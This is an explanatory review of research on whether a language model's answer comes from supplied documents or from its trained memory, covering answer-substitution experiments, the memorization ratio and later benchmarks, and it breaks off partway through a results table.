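# Telling whether a language model's answer came from the supplied documents or from its memory

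## What does it mean for an answer to come from a document or from memory?

A large language model can answer a factual question from memory or from text supplied with the question. Its memory is the large amount of factual information stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The supplied text might be a web page, a contract or a company's refund policy. Many products fetch this text automatically, and their users tend to assume that the answer comes from it. Source attribution means determining which of the two produced a given answer. This is hard mainly because the answer often reads the same either way.

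*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War. If a model answers "Germany" with no document supplied, we know the answer came from its weights because it had no other source. If the model is also given a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, the same answer could have come from either the passage or the weights. Longpre and colleagues then replaced "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan". An answer of "Taiwan" would point to the passage, since a model is unlikely to produce it unaided, while "Germany", the answer in their example, points to the weights. A reader can infer the source from the answer alone only when the passage has been altered this way. Almost nobody plants false answers in their own documents outside research,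 so in ordinary use the answer mostly could have come from either source.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If *q* is the question, *c* the document and *y*₁, *y*₂, … the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of such steps:

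P(*y* | *c*, *q*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*, *q*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *q*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *c*, *q*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The document is part of the same sequence that holds the question and the answer so far. The weights determine the function P, and the model could not process the document without them, so every answer depends on the weights in a trivial sense. The question of source is narrower and concerns only where the particular fact in the answer, "Germany" or "Taiwan", came from.

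Nearly all current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and each block updates it. The vector at one token position after one block is called a hidden state. Every component adds its output to a running total at that position, called the residual stream.

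Two kinds of component do most of the adding. An attention head gathers information from other positions. At position *i* it computes

head*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* α*ᵢⱼ* v*ⱼ*, for all positions *j* up to and including *i*,

where v*ⱼ* is a vector derived from position *j* and the weights α*ᵢⱼ*, which sum to one, set how much of it the head takes. A feed-forward layer looks at one position only. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain a common reading of it as a key-value memory: some of its weights detect patterns in the residual stream (the keys), and a match adds a stored vector (the value). At the top of the stack, a final step turns the last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

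Attention heads are therefore the only route by which a document's text can reach the position where the model produces its answer, and feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look for stored facts. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that a head's output comes from the document or that a feed-forward layer's output comes from memory. Heads can also read from the question's tokens, where earlier layers may already have added a remembered fact, and feed-forward layers process whatever the heads bring in. The model adds all these outputs into one stream, so the final probability of "Germany" doesn't show whether the answer came from the document or from memory.

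### Memory, context and the closed-book test

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, or parameters, with no document in the prompt. Context is the text supplied in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the term and made clear much of the method's appeal, which is that people can inspect a collection of documents and replace it when the world changes, without retraining the model.

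A knowledge conflict is a case in which context and parametric memory give different answers, as with the passage about Taiwan. To create one on purpose, an experimenter must first find out what the model's memory contains. The usual method is the closed-book test, in which the experimenter asks the question without documents and checks whether the model answers correctly. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call their version of this test an "operational proxy" for parametric memory. The caution is justified, because the test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

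A model can pass a closed-book test without knowing the fact in any demanding sense. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, yet complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They compare such tests with definitions of knowledge from philosophy. Several of these definitions exclude lucky guesses, but a test with a single closed-book question counts a lucky guess as correct.

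Failures are at least as hard to interpret. A model may fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, even though it can say where Oasis first played. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this example to distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it, which a simple test does not separate. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it usually reproduces it in at least one setting that resembles the original Wikipedia text. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers all four questions about it correctly, with the wording and direction varied. Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the benchmark, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before answering.

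Whether a model answers correctly from memory depends on how one asks, sometimes in ways unrelated to the fact. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning text with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised closed-book accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, for 9% of questions, a score computed from the model's internals ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

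A model's memory may also hold more than one answer to a question. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), four open-weight models gave an outdated fact in cases where the experimenters could verifiably elicit the newer one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of those cases. A document with the current fact would then contradict the model's answer on the closed-book test but match another answer stored in the same weights.

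Experimenters can at least choose whether to risk counting too many facts as known or too few. Brink and colleagues needed examples in which only the document could supply the answer, so they asked about each fact in three formats and counted it as known if the model succeeded in any of them. Even by this generous rule, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of the names the researchers drew from Wikipedia. A better test would still show only what the model could have answered without the document, while source attribution concerns how it arrived at its answer when the document was there.

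### Truth, support and use

An answer is true if it matches the world. The document supports an answer that it states or implies, and the model used the document if the document helped cause the answer.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines support under the name "Attributable to Identified Sources". Informally, a document P supports a statement s if a reader would accept "According to P, s". In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the output. They rightly object that two separate fields use the word "attribution" for both. Their contributive sources are mainly training documents. Brink and colleagues apply contributive attribution to the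 choice between memory and context.

Whether an answer is true is independent of whether the model used the document and whether the document supports the answer. A model that reads the altered passage and answers "Taiwan" has used the document, and the document fully supports the answer, but the answer is false. The same can happen when nobody has tampered with the document. Gizmodo reported that when Microsoft's assistant Copilot was asked about bird flu, it relied on a BBC article from 2006 and described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way.

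Support and use also come apart. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?", and the same question can fill all four combinations:

| | The model used the document | The model did not use the document |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the answer** | The document names Berlin as the capital. The model takes "Berlin" from it. | The document names Berlin as the capital. The model answers "Berlin" from memory, and would have done so whatever the document contained. |
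| **The document does not support the answer** | The document praises Hamburg's harbour and never mentions a capital. The prominent name leads the model to answer "Hamburg". | The document is about penguins. The model answers "Berlin" from memory. |

A person can detect everything in the bottom row by comparing the answer with the document. A classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another can do the same, with some errors. Neither needs access to the model. The comparison does not distinguish the two bottom cells, but for many purposes this does not matter, since neither answer has the support the user wanted.

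In the top row, both cells have the same document and the same answer, so no method that looks only at these two texts can tell the cells apart. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) say in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that this situation is common, because the collections that RAG systems search often overlap with the text on which the models trained. If a system retrieves Wikipedia pages for a model that trained on Wikipedia, many of its answers will fall in the top row. Separating the cells requires other evidence, either from the model's internals or from running the model again with a different input.

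The table simplifies by treating use as a yes-or-no matter. The document and memory may each have been enough to produce the same answer (overdetermination), in which case it is unclear what "the source" refers to. Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason* (2026), models answered paired questions about factual documents and fictitious counterparts. When a model got only one question of a pair right, it was more often the factual one. Familiarity evidently helped, but this result does not establish that the models were copying remembered answers.

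### Why the difference matters in practice

Whether an answer came from the document or from memory matters when people rely on the system for the next answer. For a single answer that somebody has checked against the document, the source seems to matter little, because the reader already has the evidence. Suppose a shop's refund period is 30 days, as it is at many other shops. A model that answers "30 days" from memory, without using the shop's policy, will pass every check. If the shop then changes the period to 14 days, the model will still answer "30 days". Hidden reliance on memory does the most damage when documents have been corrected, which is also when RAG should be most useful. With private documents, the model's weights probably never held the specific fact, so an answer from memory can at most reflect what such documents usually contain.

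Brink and colleagues describe a mistake of this general sort by Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer they had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline was liable for the misinformation. Comparing the answer with the written policy would have caught the mistake, because nothing in the policy supported it, but the same check would not reveal that a chatbot had ignored the policy if its answer happened to be right.

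An outdated answer could also have come from either source. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2025), one answer in five had major accuracy problems, which included outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one of the organisations that Francis was the Pope, although he had already died. The most obvious explanation is that the models relied on outdated memory, but an assistant that searches the web could have given the same answer after finding an old article. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites a benchmark called HoH, in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the system had also retrieved current ones.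 Better retrieval would help if the error came from an old article, but would do little if the model ignored what it retrieved.

Citations make this confusion more likely, because readers naturally assume that a link after a sentence shows where the sentence came from. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants trusted the answers more when citations were present, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking citations is worthwhile and would expose a random link, but it shows only whether the cited document supports the statement. For a citation to be faithful, Wallat and colleagues also require that the document had a causal effect on the statement, which a reader cannot see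 by following the link.

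## What happens when the answer in a document is replaced with another?

The passage about Taiwan comes from a larger experiment in which Longpre and colleagues edited many passages in the same way. Their models date from 2021 and are far smaller than today's best, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the procedure and the measure that came with it.

### How the substitution works

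Longpre and colleagues tested systems with two parts: a retriever, which searches for a relevant passage, and a reader, which answers the question from that passage. Their main reader was T5, a language model of the time. They fine-tuned it (trained it further for one task) on questions paired with a single retrieved passage. Most of the questions came from Natural Questions, a widely used question-answering dataset, and others from NewsQA, which covers news articles. The test then had five steps:

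1. Software that recognises names picks out the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. The reader answers each question with the original passage, and the experimenters keep the questions it gets right.
3. Software replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with something else.
4. The reader answers the same question again, this time with the altered passage.
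5. The experimenters sort each reply as the *original* answer, the *substitute* that now stands in the passage, or some *other* answer.

Unlike in a closed-book test, a correct reply in step 2 doesn't show that the reader has the answer in memory, because it could have taken the answer from the passage. It is fair to assume the reader has some memory of the answers to questions in its training data, but for new questions there may have been no conflict between its memory and the altered passage.

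Longpre and colleagues defined four ways to choose the replacement. Their example pairs the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

| Kind of passage | What replaces "Saint Peter" | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 98% | 91% |
| Alias substitution | Another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
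| Corpus substitution | A random answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as Mary Quant, a fashion designer | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity substitution | Someone from the database Wikidata whose Wikipedia page has a chosen level of traffic, such as John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type, such as the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

The last two columns come from a check in which the researchers themselves graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples of each kind. For fluency, they judged whether the new name fitted the passage grammatically. For correctness, a grader read the question and the passage and marked the words that answered the question, and the researchers compared these with the intended answer. The two matched for 91% of the untouched passages but only 82% of the corpus-substituted ones. Because people also missed the substitute in almost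 a fifth of these altered passages, a model's failure to give it in those cases is weak evidence that the model relied on memory.

Corpus substitution is the main test. Alias substitution replaces the answer with another name for the same entity (Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person), so it creates no conflict and measures how much a harmless edit disrupts the model's answers. In this test, T5 gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time. Type swaps deliberately produce absurd passages, such as one in which the United Nations guards heaven, and a model that keeps its original answer in such cases is arguably behaving sensibly.

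### The memorization ratio and what it leaves out

To summarise the replies in one number, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio,

M = p*ₒ* / (p*ₒ* + p*ₛ*),

where p*ₒ* is the share of replies that give the original answer and p*ₛ* the share that give the substitute. Suppose a model produces 100 replies, of which 20 are original, 60 are substitutes and 20 are something else. Its ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. Now suppose a second model produces 10 original answers, 30 substitutes and 60 others. Its ratio is 10 / (10 + 30), which is also 25%, although it gave the answer in the passage only half as often. The ratio compares the two identifiable sources with each other and ignores every reply that matches neither.

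The replies left out of the ratio were common and varied. Longpre and colleagues sorted 40 of them from the corpus-substitution test by hand. A fifth were the original or the substitute answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which exact-match scoring had rejected. In 17.5%, the model had picked an irrelevant phrase from the passage. The largest group, 47.5%, were neither the original answer nor anything in the passage. For example, one passage had been edited to give the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". An invented answer like this comes more from the model's weights than from the passage, but it doesn't count as memory in the ratio, so a model can have a low ratio and still often ignore the document.

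The reader trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it gave the original answer in up to 20%. The reader trained on NewsQA gave the original in up to 75%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates one of the Natural Questions results as 17% original and 47% substitute. The ratio of original answers to original and substitute answers combined is therefore 17/64, or 27%, which excludes the 36% of replies that gave neither.

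Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gives the 47% figure the opposite meaning, crediting Longpre and colleagues with finding that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, across seven models. The original paper reports no such result. Most likely, the share of replies that followed the passage was misreported as the share that ignored it.

### What raised and lowered the ratio

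Familiarity with the question made the largest difference. The ratio was 29.5% on Natural Questions items from the model's own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On NewsQA, a different kind of text, it was 9.3%. The model may have had no competing answer to fall back on when the answer was new, so the 1.5% does not prove that it reads new material carefully.

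The ratio also rose with model size. Longpre and colleagues compared versions of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and on familiar questions the ratio climbed from under 15% to at least 50%, with no sign of levelling off. But the trend did not carry over to the next generation of models. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Si and colleagues ran the same kind of substitution on GPT-3 models in 2023, the models kept their original answer less often, and the larger ones followed the passage more. A plausible reason is that T5's size effect came partly from fine-tuning, in which a larger model can memorise more of the training answers.

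By contrast, better retrieval during training reduced memorization. Longpre and colleagues trained readers on passages that the retriever had ranked lower and lower, so that fewer of them contained the answer. The worse the training passages, the higher the memorization ratio at test time. Readers trained on passages that always contained the answer showed much less memorization. This makes sense because training rewards the right answer even when the passage lacks it, and the reader can then produce it only from its weights. After enough such examples, the reader learns that passages are unreliable.

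Some results also depended on the types of the original and replacement answers. When a type swap replaced a date or number with text, the reader gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this could at least partly protect systems against obviously false text planted in their documents. They also tested a reader that can only select a stretch of the passage. Its ratio was necessarily negligible, but it still chose a wrong stretch for at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the edit, and for 27% on NewsQA.

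The reader's confidence is only a weak sign of whether it ignored the passage. For Natural Questions training items, the reader was more confident with the original passage than with the altered one in 74% of cases. Among the cases where it repeated the original answer, which are the ones a user would want to catch, the figure was only 63%, and 50% would mean no relation. The comparison also needs both versions of the passage, which a user doesn't have.

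Longpre and colleagues also found a remedy. They took the retrieved training passages that contained the right answer, made corpus-substituted copies, and added these to the training data with the substitute as the new correct answer. The copies amounted to a quarter of the original training set. The results were large:

| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy on unaltered passages before | Accuracy after |
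|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training items | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New questions, answer not seen | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell only on the items that the reader could previously have memorised, and it rose on all the others. Evidently, training had produced the reliance on memory, and different training could largely remove it. But a reader trained this way has learned to repeat whatever name is in the passage, true or false. Its training also used the same kind of edit as the test, so the near-zero ratios are weak evidence of how it handles other kinds of conflict.

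### Many passages instead of one

A year later, Chen and colleagues reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists the two papers among "seemingly contradictory findings" because models relied too heavily on memory in the earlier paper but mostly followed the retrieved text in Chen and colleagues' paper.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied the reader Fusion-in-Decoder. It also builds on T5, but it processes up to 100 retrieved passages, each together with the question, and draws on all of them at once to write the answer. Its answers appeared nowhere in the passages for only 3.4% of Natural Questions items and 6.2% of those in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Chen and colleagues then repeated the substitution test, replacing the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. The last column below covers answers that were neither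 the original nor the substitute.

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Original | Substitute | Ratio | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% | 44.2% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% | 27.6% |

These are the Natural Questions results. On TriviaQA the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

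The two papers are compatible, because Longpre and colleagues had already found that better retrieval in training lowers the ratio. A single retrieved passage contained the answer for 48.5% of questions, while a set of 100 contained it for 88.7%, so the reader trained on 100 passages could find the answer in them far more often. The bottom row of the table supports this explanation, because the reader trained on 100 passages but tested with only one still had a ratio of just 1.5%. The low ratio therefore can't be due to 100 altered passages outweighing the reader's memory. The reader's learned expectations about passages seem to have mattered more.

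With 20 passages, half the reader's replies matched neither the old answer nor its replacement, so a ratio of 2% doesn't mean that it gave the passage's answer 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found signs that the reader copied names regardless of what the text said about them. They edited a passage about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, to say that the 1995 team "did not win" its division. After edits of this kind, readers still tended to return the old answer with high confidence. In the previous section's terms, such a reader has used the passage, but the passage doesn't support its answer.

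Memory still had an influence. When Chen and colleagues altered only some of the retrieved passages, so that they conflicted, reader models tended to give the answer that matched their memory. Real search results often conflict in this way because some pages are out of date. A model may then cite a genuine passage for an answer that its memory helped select, and counting original and substituted answers cannot separate the passage's influence from that of memory.

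### Do edited passages stand in for real ones?

Replacing a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. In one example of corpus substitution, "Mary Quant" replaces "Saint Peter" as the guard of the gates of heaven, but the passage still describes the keeper of the "keys to the kingdom". A model trained on a lot of text about Saint Peter may give the original answer partly because of these remaining clues. Models accept false passages more readily when the passages are written fluently from scratch. If the remaining clues do affect the answer, the substitution test exaggerates how often models would ignore an ordinary document.

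In most practical uses of retrieval, the document is right and the model's memory is wrong or out of date, which is the reverse of the substitution test. Kortukov and colleagues tried to measure this case by finding questions that models answered incorrectly without a document, then supplying a genuine document with the right answer. For example, when asked what disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the model answered malaria from memory, but the correct answer, given in the document, was cholera.

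The model first answers questions from six datasets without documents. The researchers then remove every question on which the model's answer does not really conflict with the document. One classifier judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one, and another removes answers that the document also supports, for instance because they are only less specific. Finally, the model answers the remaining questions with the document, and the researchers classify each reply as a correct update, an incorrect update, or a retained wrong answer.

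Kortukov and colleagues found that models rarely kept their answer from memory when the document contradicted it. Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 0.4–3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, Mistral 7B in 0.1–3.3%, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B in 0.1–6.2%. They conclude that models ignoring conflicting documents "is not a significant practical problem". In about 77% of replies the model switched to the correct answer, and in about 21% it switched to a different answer that was scored as wrong. They inspected 100 of Mixtral's replies in this second group and found that most involved formatting, faulty labels or misreading. Only 4 were answers that didn't appear in the document.

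These numbers depended heavily on the scoring. When the researchers used exact match instead of the filtering, retained answers appeared to make up 2.1–9.2% of replies. Many of these were correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "three" for "3", which there was no reason to change. Any experiment that labels answers by comparing strings is open to this error.

The two experiments differ in more than the realism of their documents, so realism may not explain the low rates. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that their reader model answered correctly, many of them from its training data. Kortukov and colleagues kept questions that the models answered wrongly. A wrong answer is often little more than a guess, which a document can presumably override more easily than a well-learned fact. The newer models had also learned to follow instructions, and were usually prompted to extract the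 answer from the context. A fairer comparison would hold the model and the strength of its memory fixed and vary only the document. This is hard to do with genuine corrections, because a true document contradicts a model's memory only when that memory is wrong.

The remaining failures were more likely when the model's wrong answer also appeared somewhere in the document, a pattern Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias. For example, when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model had answered Beyoncé. It kept that answer after being given a document that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest. The wrong answer appeared in the document in 32–88% of the cases where Llama 2 7B kept it, depending on the dataset, compared with 5–28% of all cases. To test whether the mention itself had an effect, the researchers added the wrong answer after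 the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On the SQuAD dataset, this raised the rate at which Llama kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%. Blanking out the wrong answer in documents that already contained it lowered the rate, but not to zero.

These cases are hard to attribute to a source. The name Beyoncé was in both the model's memory and the document, but the document did not support it as the answer. A check that only looks for the answer's words in the retrieved text would count the answer as coming from the document.

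Kortukov and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, with one relevant document that always contained the answer. Actual search results are messier, as Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) showed with the DRUID dataset in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking organisations and searched the web for evidence on each, which gave 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Two annotators judged whether each piece of evidence was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. Half the evidence took no clear position or was insufficient to decide the matter, whereas the passage in a substitution test always contains an answer.

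Conflicts with memory were also less frequent in DRUID than in artificial datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of DRUID's supporting evidence contradicted what the model had predicted without it. In CounterFact, a set of one-sentence false facts, the figure was 97%. The researchers describe conflicts as rare in retrieved text, although 58% is more than half.

A model that judges claims can only answer true, false or undecided ("None"), so the wording of its answer gives no hint of the source. Hagström and colleagues instead measured how the evidence shifted the model's probabilities. For each of the three answers *t*, they compared its probability P(*t* | C) given the claim alone with its probability P(*t* | C, E) given the claim and the evidence, and scaled the change by the room available for it:

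ΔP(*t*) = [P(*t* | C, E) − P(*t* | C)] / [1 − P(*t* | C)] if the probability rises,

ΔP(*t*) = [P(*t* | C, E) − P(*t* | C)] / P(*t* | C) if it falls.

The score for a piece of evidence is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for answers that the evidence should make less likely. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose supporting evidence moves "true" from 0.2 to 0.6, "false" from 0.5 to 0.3 and "None" from 0.3 to 0.1. The scaled changes are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.67, so the score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.67) / 3, or about 0.52. A negative score means the evidence pushed the model away from the position it supports, which the paper calls context-repulsion.

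Hagström and colleagues often saw negative scores with artificial refuting evidence, but rarely with DRUID. Yet supporting evidence from the web also moved the models less than artificial supporting evidence did, so real text did not make the models generally more or less likely to follow the evidence. The researchers found no single feature, such as length or similarity to the claim, that predicted the effect well. The study covers two fairly small models and one task, and its analysis of features is only correlational, but it gives good reason not to assume that a percentage measured on edited sentences also applies to web pages.

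*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used both sorts of material. It tested 11 models on CounterFact, on DRUID, and on Natural Questions passages edited the way Longpre and colleagues did. Each figure below is the share of replies that began with the answer in the passage.

| Model | Original Natural Questions passage | Passage with substituted answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.2% | 54.2% |
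| Command A | 79.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 81.4% | 59.9% |

So the drop that Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 was still large in models from 2024 and 2025. Some of the drop came from models giving the original answer. Qwen's first word matched the original in 28.6% of replies to altered passages and Command A's in 12.3%, which would put their memorization ratios at very roughly 32% and 16%. These are rough comparisons at best, because the scoring looked only at first words and the experimenters did not restrict the test to questions the models could answer.

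The artificial sentences again gave different results. On CounterFact, GPT-4.1 followed the false statement in only 25.7% of cases with the default prompt, which did not tell it to rely on the stated fact, and in 95.6% with a better prompt. On the edited Natural Questions passages, where the default prompt already contained instructions and examples, changing the prompt lowered the figure from 54.2% to 49.2%. Testing only the short sentences would have wrongly suggested that careful prompting solves the problem.

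### When retrieved passages remove a correct answer

All these experiments compare two answers, the one in the document and the one in the model's memory, but sometimes the model gives neither. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) sorted questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) by whether a model could answer them without documents. The same model then answered them with passages from an ordinary retriever, and again with an "oracle" passage that was certain to contain the answer.

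When given passages, the models got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 51.2% of its correct answers with ordinary retrieval and 41.6% with the oracle passage. The 1.5-billion version lost 64.0% and 57.0%. The paper reports losses of 42–100%, but the 100% comes from a tiny model that knew only 11 of the answers. On questions that the models did not already know, the oracle passage helped surprisingly little, and the 7-billion model answered 14.6% of them correctly.

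The losses with oracle passages are more interesting for attribution, because the model failed even though the passage and its memory agreed and either should have been enough. Pandey classified 2,588 failures with oracle passages, on known and unknown questions together. In 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer. One model replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage contained the name. A document can change an answer without supplying the new one, so a changed answer is poor evidence that the model took anything from the text.

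The general size of the effect is uncertain. By design, the "known" questions start at 100% correct, so any change counts as a loss. Exact-match scoring also rejected correct answers given in full sentences; counting those would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The comparison with *CUB* raises a bigger doubt, because the same model, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, gave the passage's answer there for 76.2% of original Natural Questions passages. Questions that the model already knew can't account for a gap that large, but differences in set-up might. Pandey ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form and found the oracle passages by searching for the answer's wording, so some may mention the answer only in passing. *CUB* also supplied worked examples in the prompt.

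A smaller result from the same paper is easier to accept. When Pandey tested Llama 3.1 8B without the heavy compression on 200 Natural Questions items, its accuracy fell from 24.0% with no documents to 17.5% with the best of three retrieval methods. The study's retrievers usually failed to find a passage with the answer, so most of the text the model received was irrelevant.

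## When do models follow the document, and when do they keep to memory?

The rates in the previous section differ greatly, sometimes for the same model. Each rate applies to a particular combination of document, fact, model, wording and task, and a change in any of these can alter the rate substantially.

### The document

To avoid the clues that an edited passage keeps to its old answer, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. Most of their questions came from PopQA, a collection of simple questions about people, places and works. They prepared the questions separately for each model:

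1. The model answers without documents and writes a paragraph of background that supports its answer.
2. The experimenters choose a different answer, and ChatGPT writes a realistic passage in support of it.
3. A classifier checks that each passage supports the answer it should support.
4. The model answers again with its own paragraph as the document. If its answer changes, the experimenters drop the question.

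The last step removes the model's weakly held answers. Some of the remaining answers are wrong, since a model can hold wrong answers as strongly as correct ones. In the test, the model chose between its remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

Passages with a swapped name often failed to change the answer. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. when given a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. Passages written from scratch changed the answer much more often, even though the models were instructed to use their own knowledge as well as the information supplied. With two such passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept to its memory. They attributed 34 to an ambiguous passage, a question that gave away its answer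 (such as which sport EuroBasket 1953 involved), or a clash with common sense, such as a passage about black snow.

They credit the coherence of the new passages. That is plausible, but the passages also contain arguments and invented evidence for the new answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) made a similar comparison on 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, every model gave the false answer more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

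Extra length alone doesn't explain this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the single false sentence with 128 tokens about plant cells inserted between it and the question. With this filler, Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, favoured the false answer in 93% of cases, up from 29%. But the same filler lowered the rate for one of the Ministral-3 models by 38.8 percentage points. Only text that supported the false answer shifted every model in the same direction.

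Repeating a false fact also makes models more likely to favour it, at least in Pythia, the only family on which Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition. When the false fact was stated twice, models of every size favoured it in 85–97% of cases. The smallest Pythia model was apparently little affected by the sentence's meaning, since it favoured the false capital just as often when the sentence denied it ("The capital of Poland is not London"). In the largest model, the denial reduced the share of cases favouring the false capital from 51% to 9%.

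Models also generally adopt a document's answer less often the further it is from the correct one, as Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found in *ClashEval*. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, and prepared several altered documents for each. They changed numbers to between a tenth of the correct value and ten times it, and changed names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene), more heavily or comically (Blob Lawnface). In one example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg, while the original document gave 30 mg. The model used the document's figure when it was 30 or 45, but answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

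However, an altered answer's distance from the original only roughly indicates how implausible it is. The dataset lists the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a time ten times as long, just over eight minutes. This counts as an "extreme" error, but it is much easier to believe than the supposedly correct answer.

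A system often retrieves several documents, and they may disagree. Xie and colleagues simulated this by mixing passages supporting the remembered answer with passages supporting the new one. The last three columns show the memorization ratio on PopQA.

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages for the new answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
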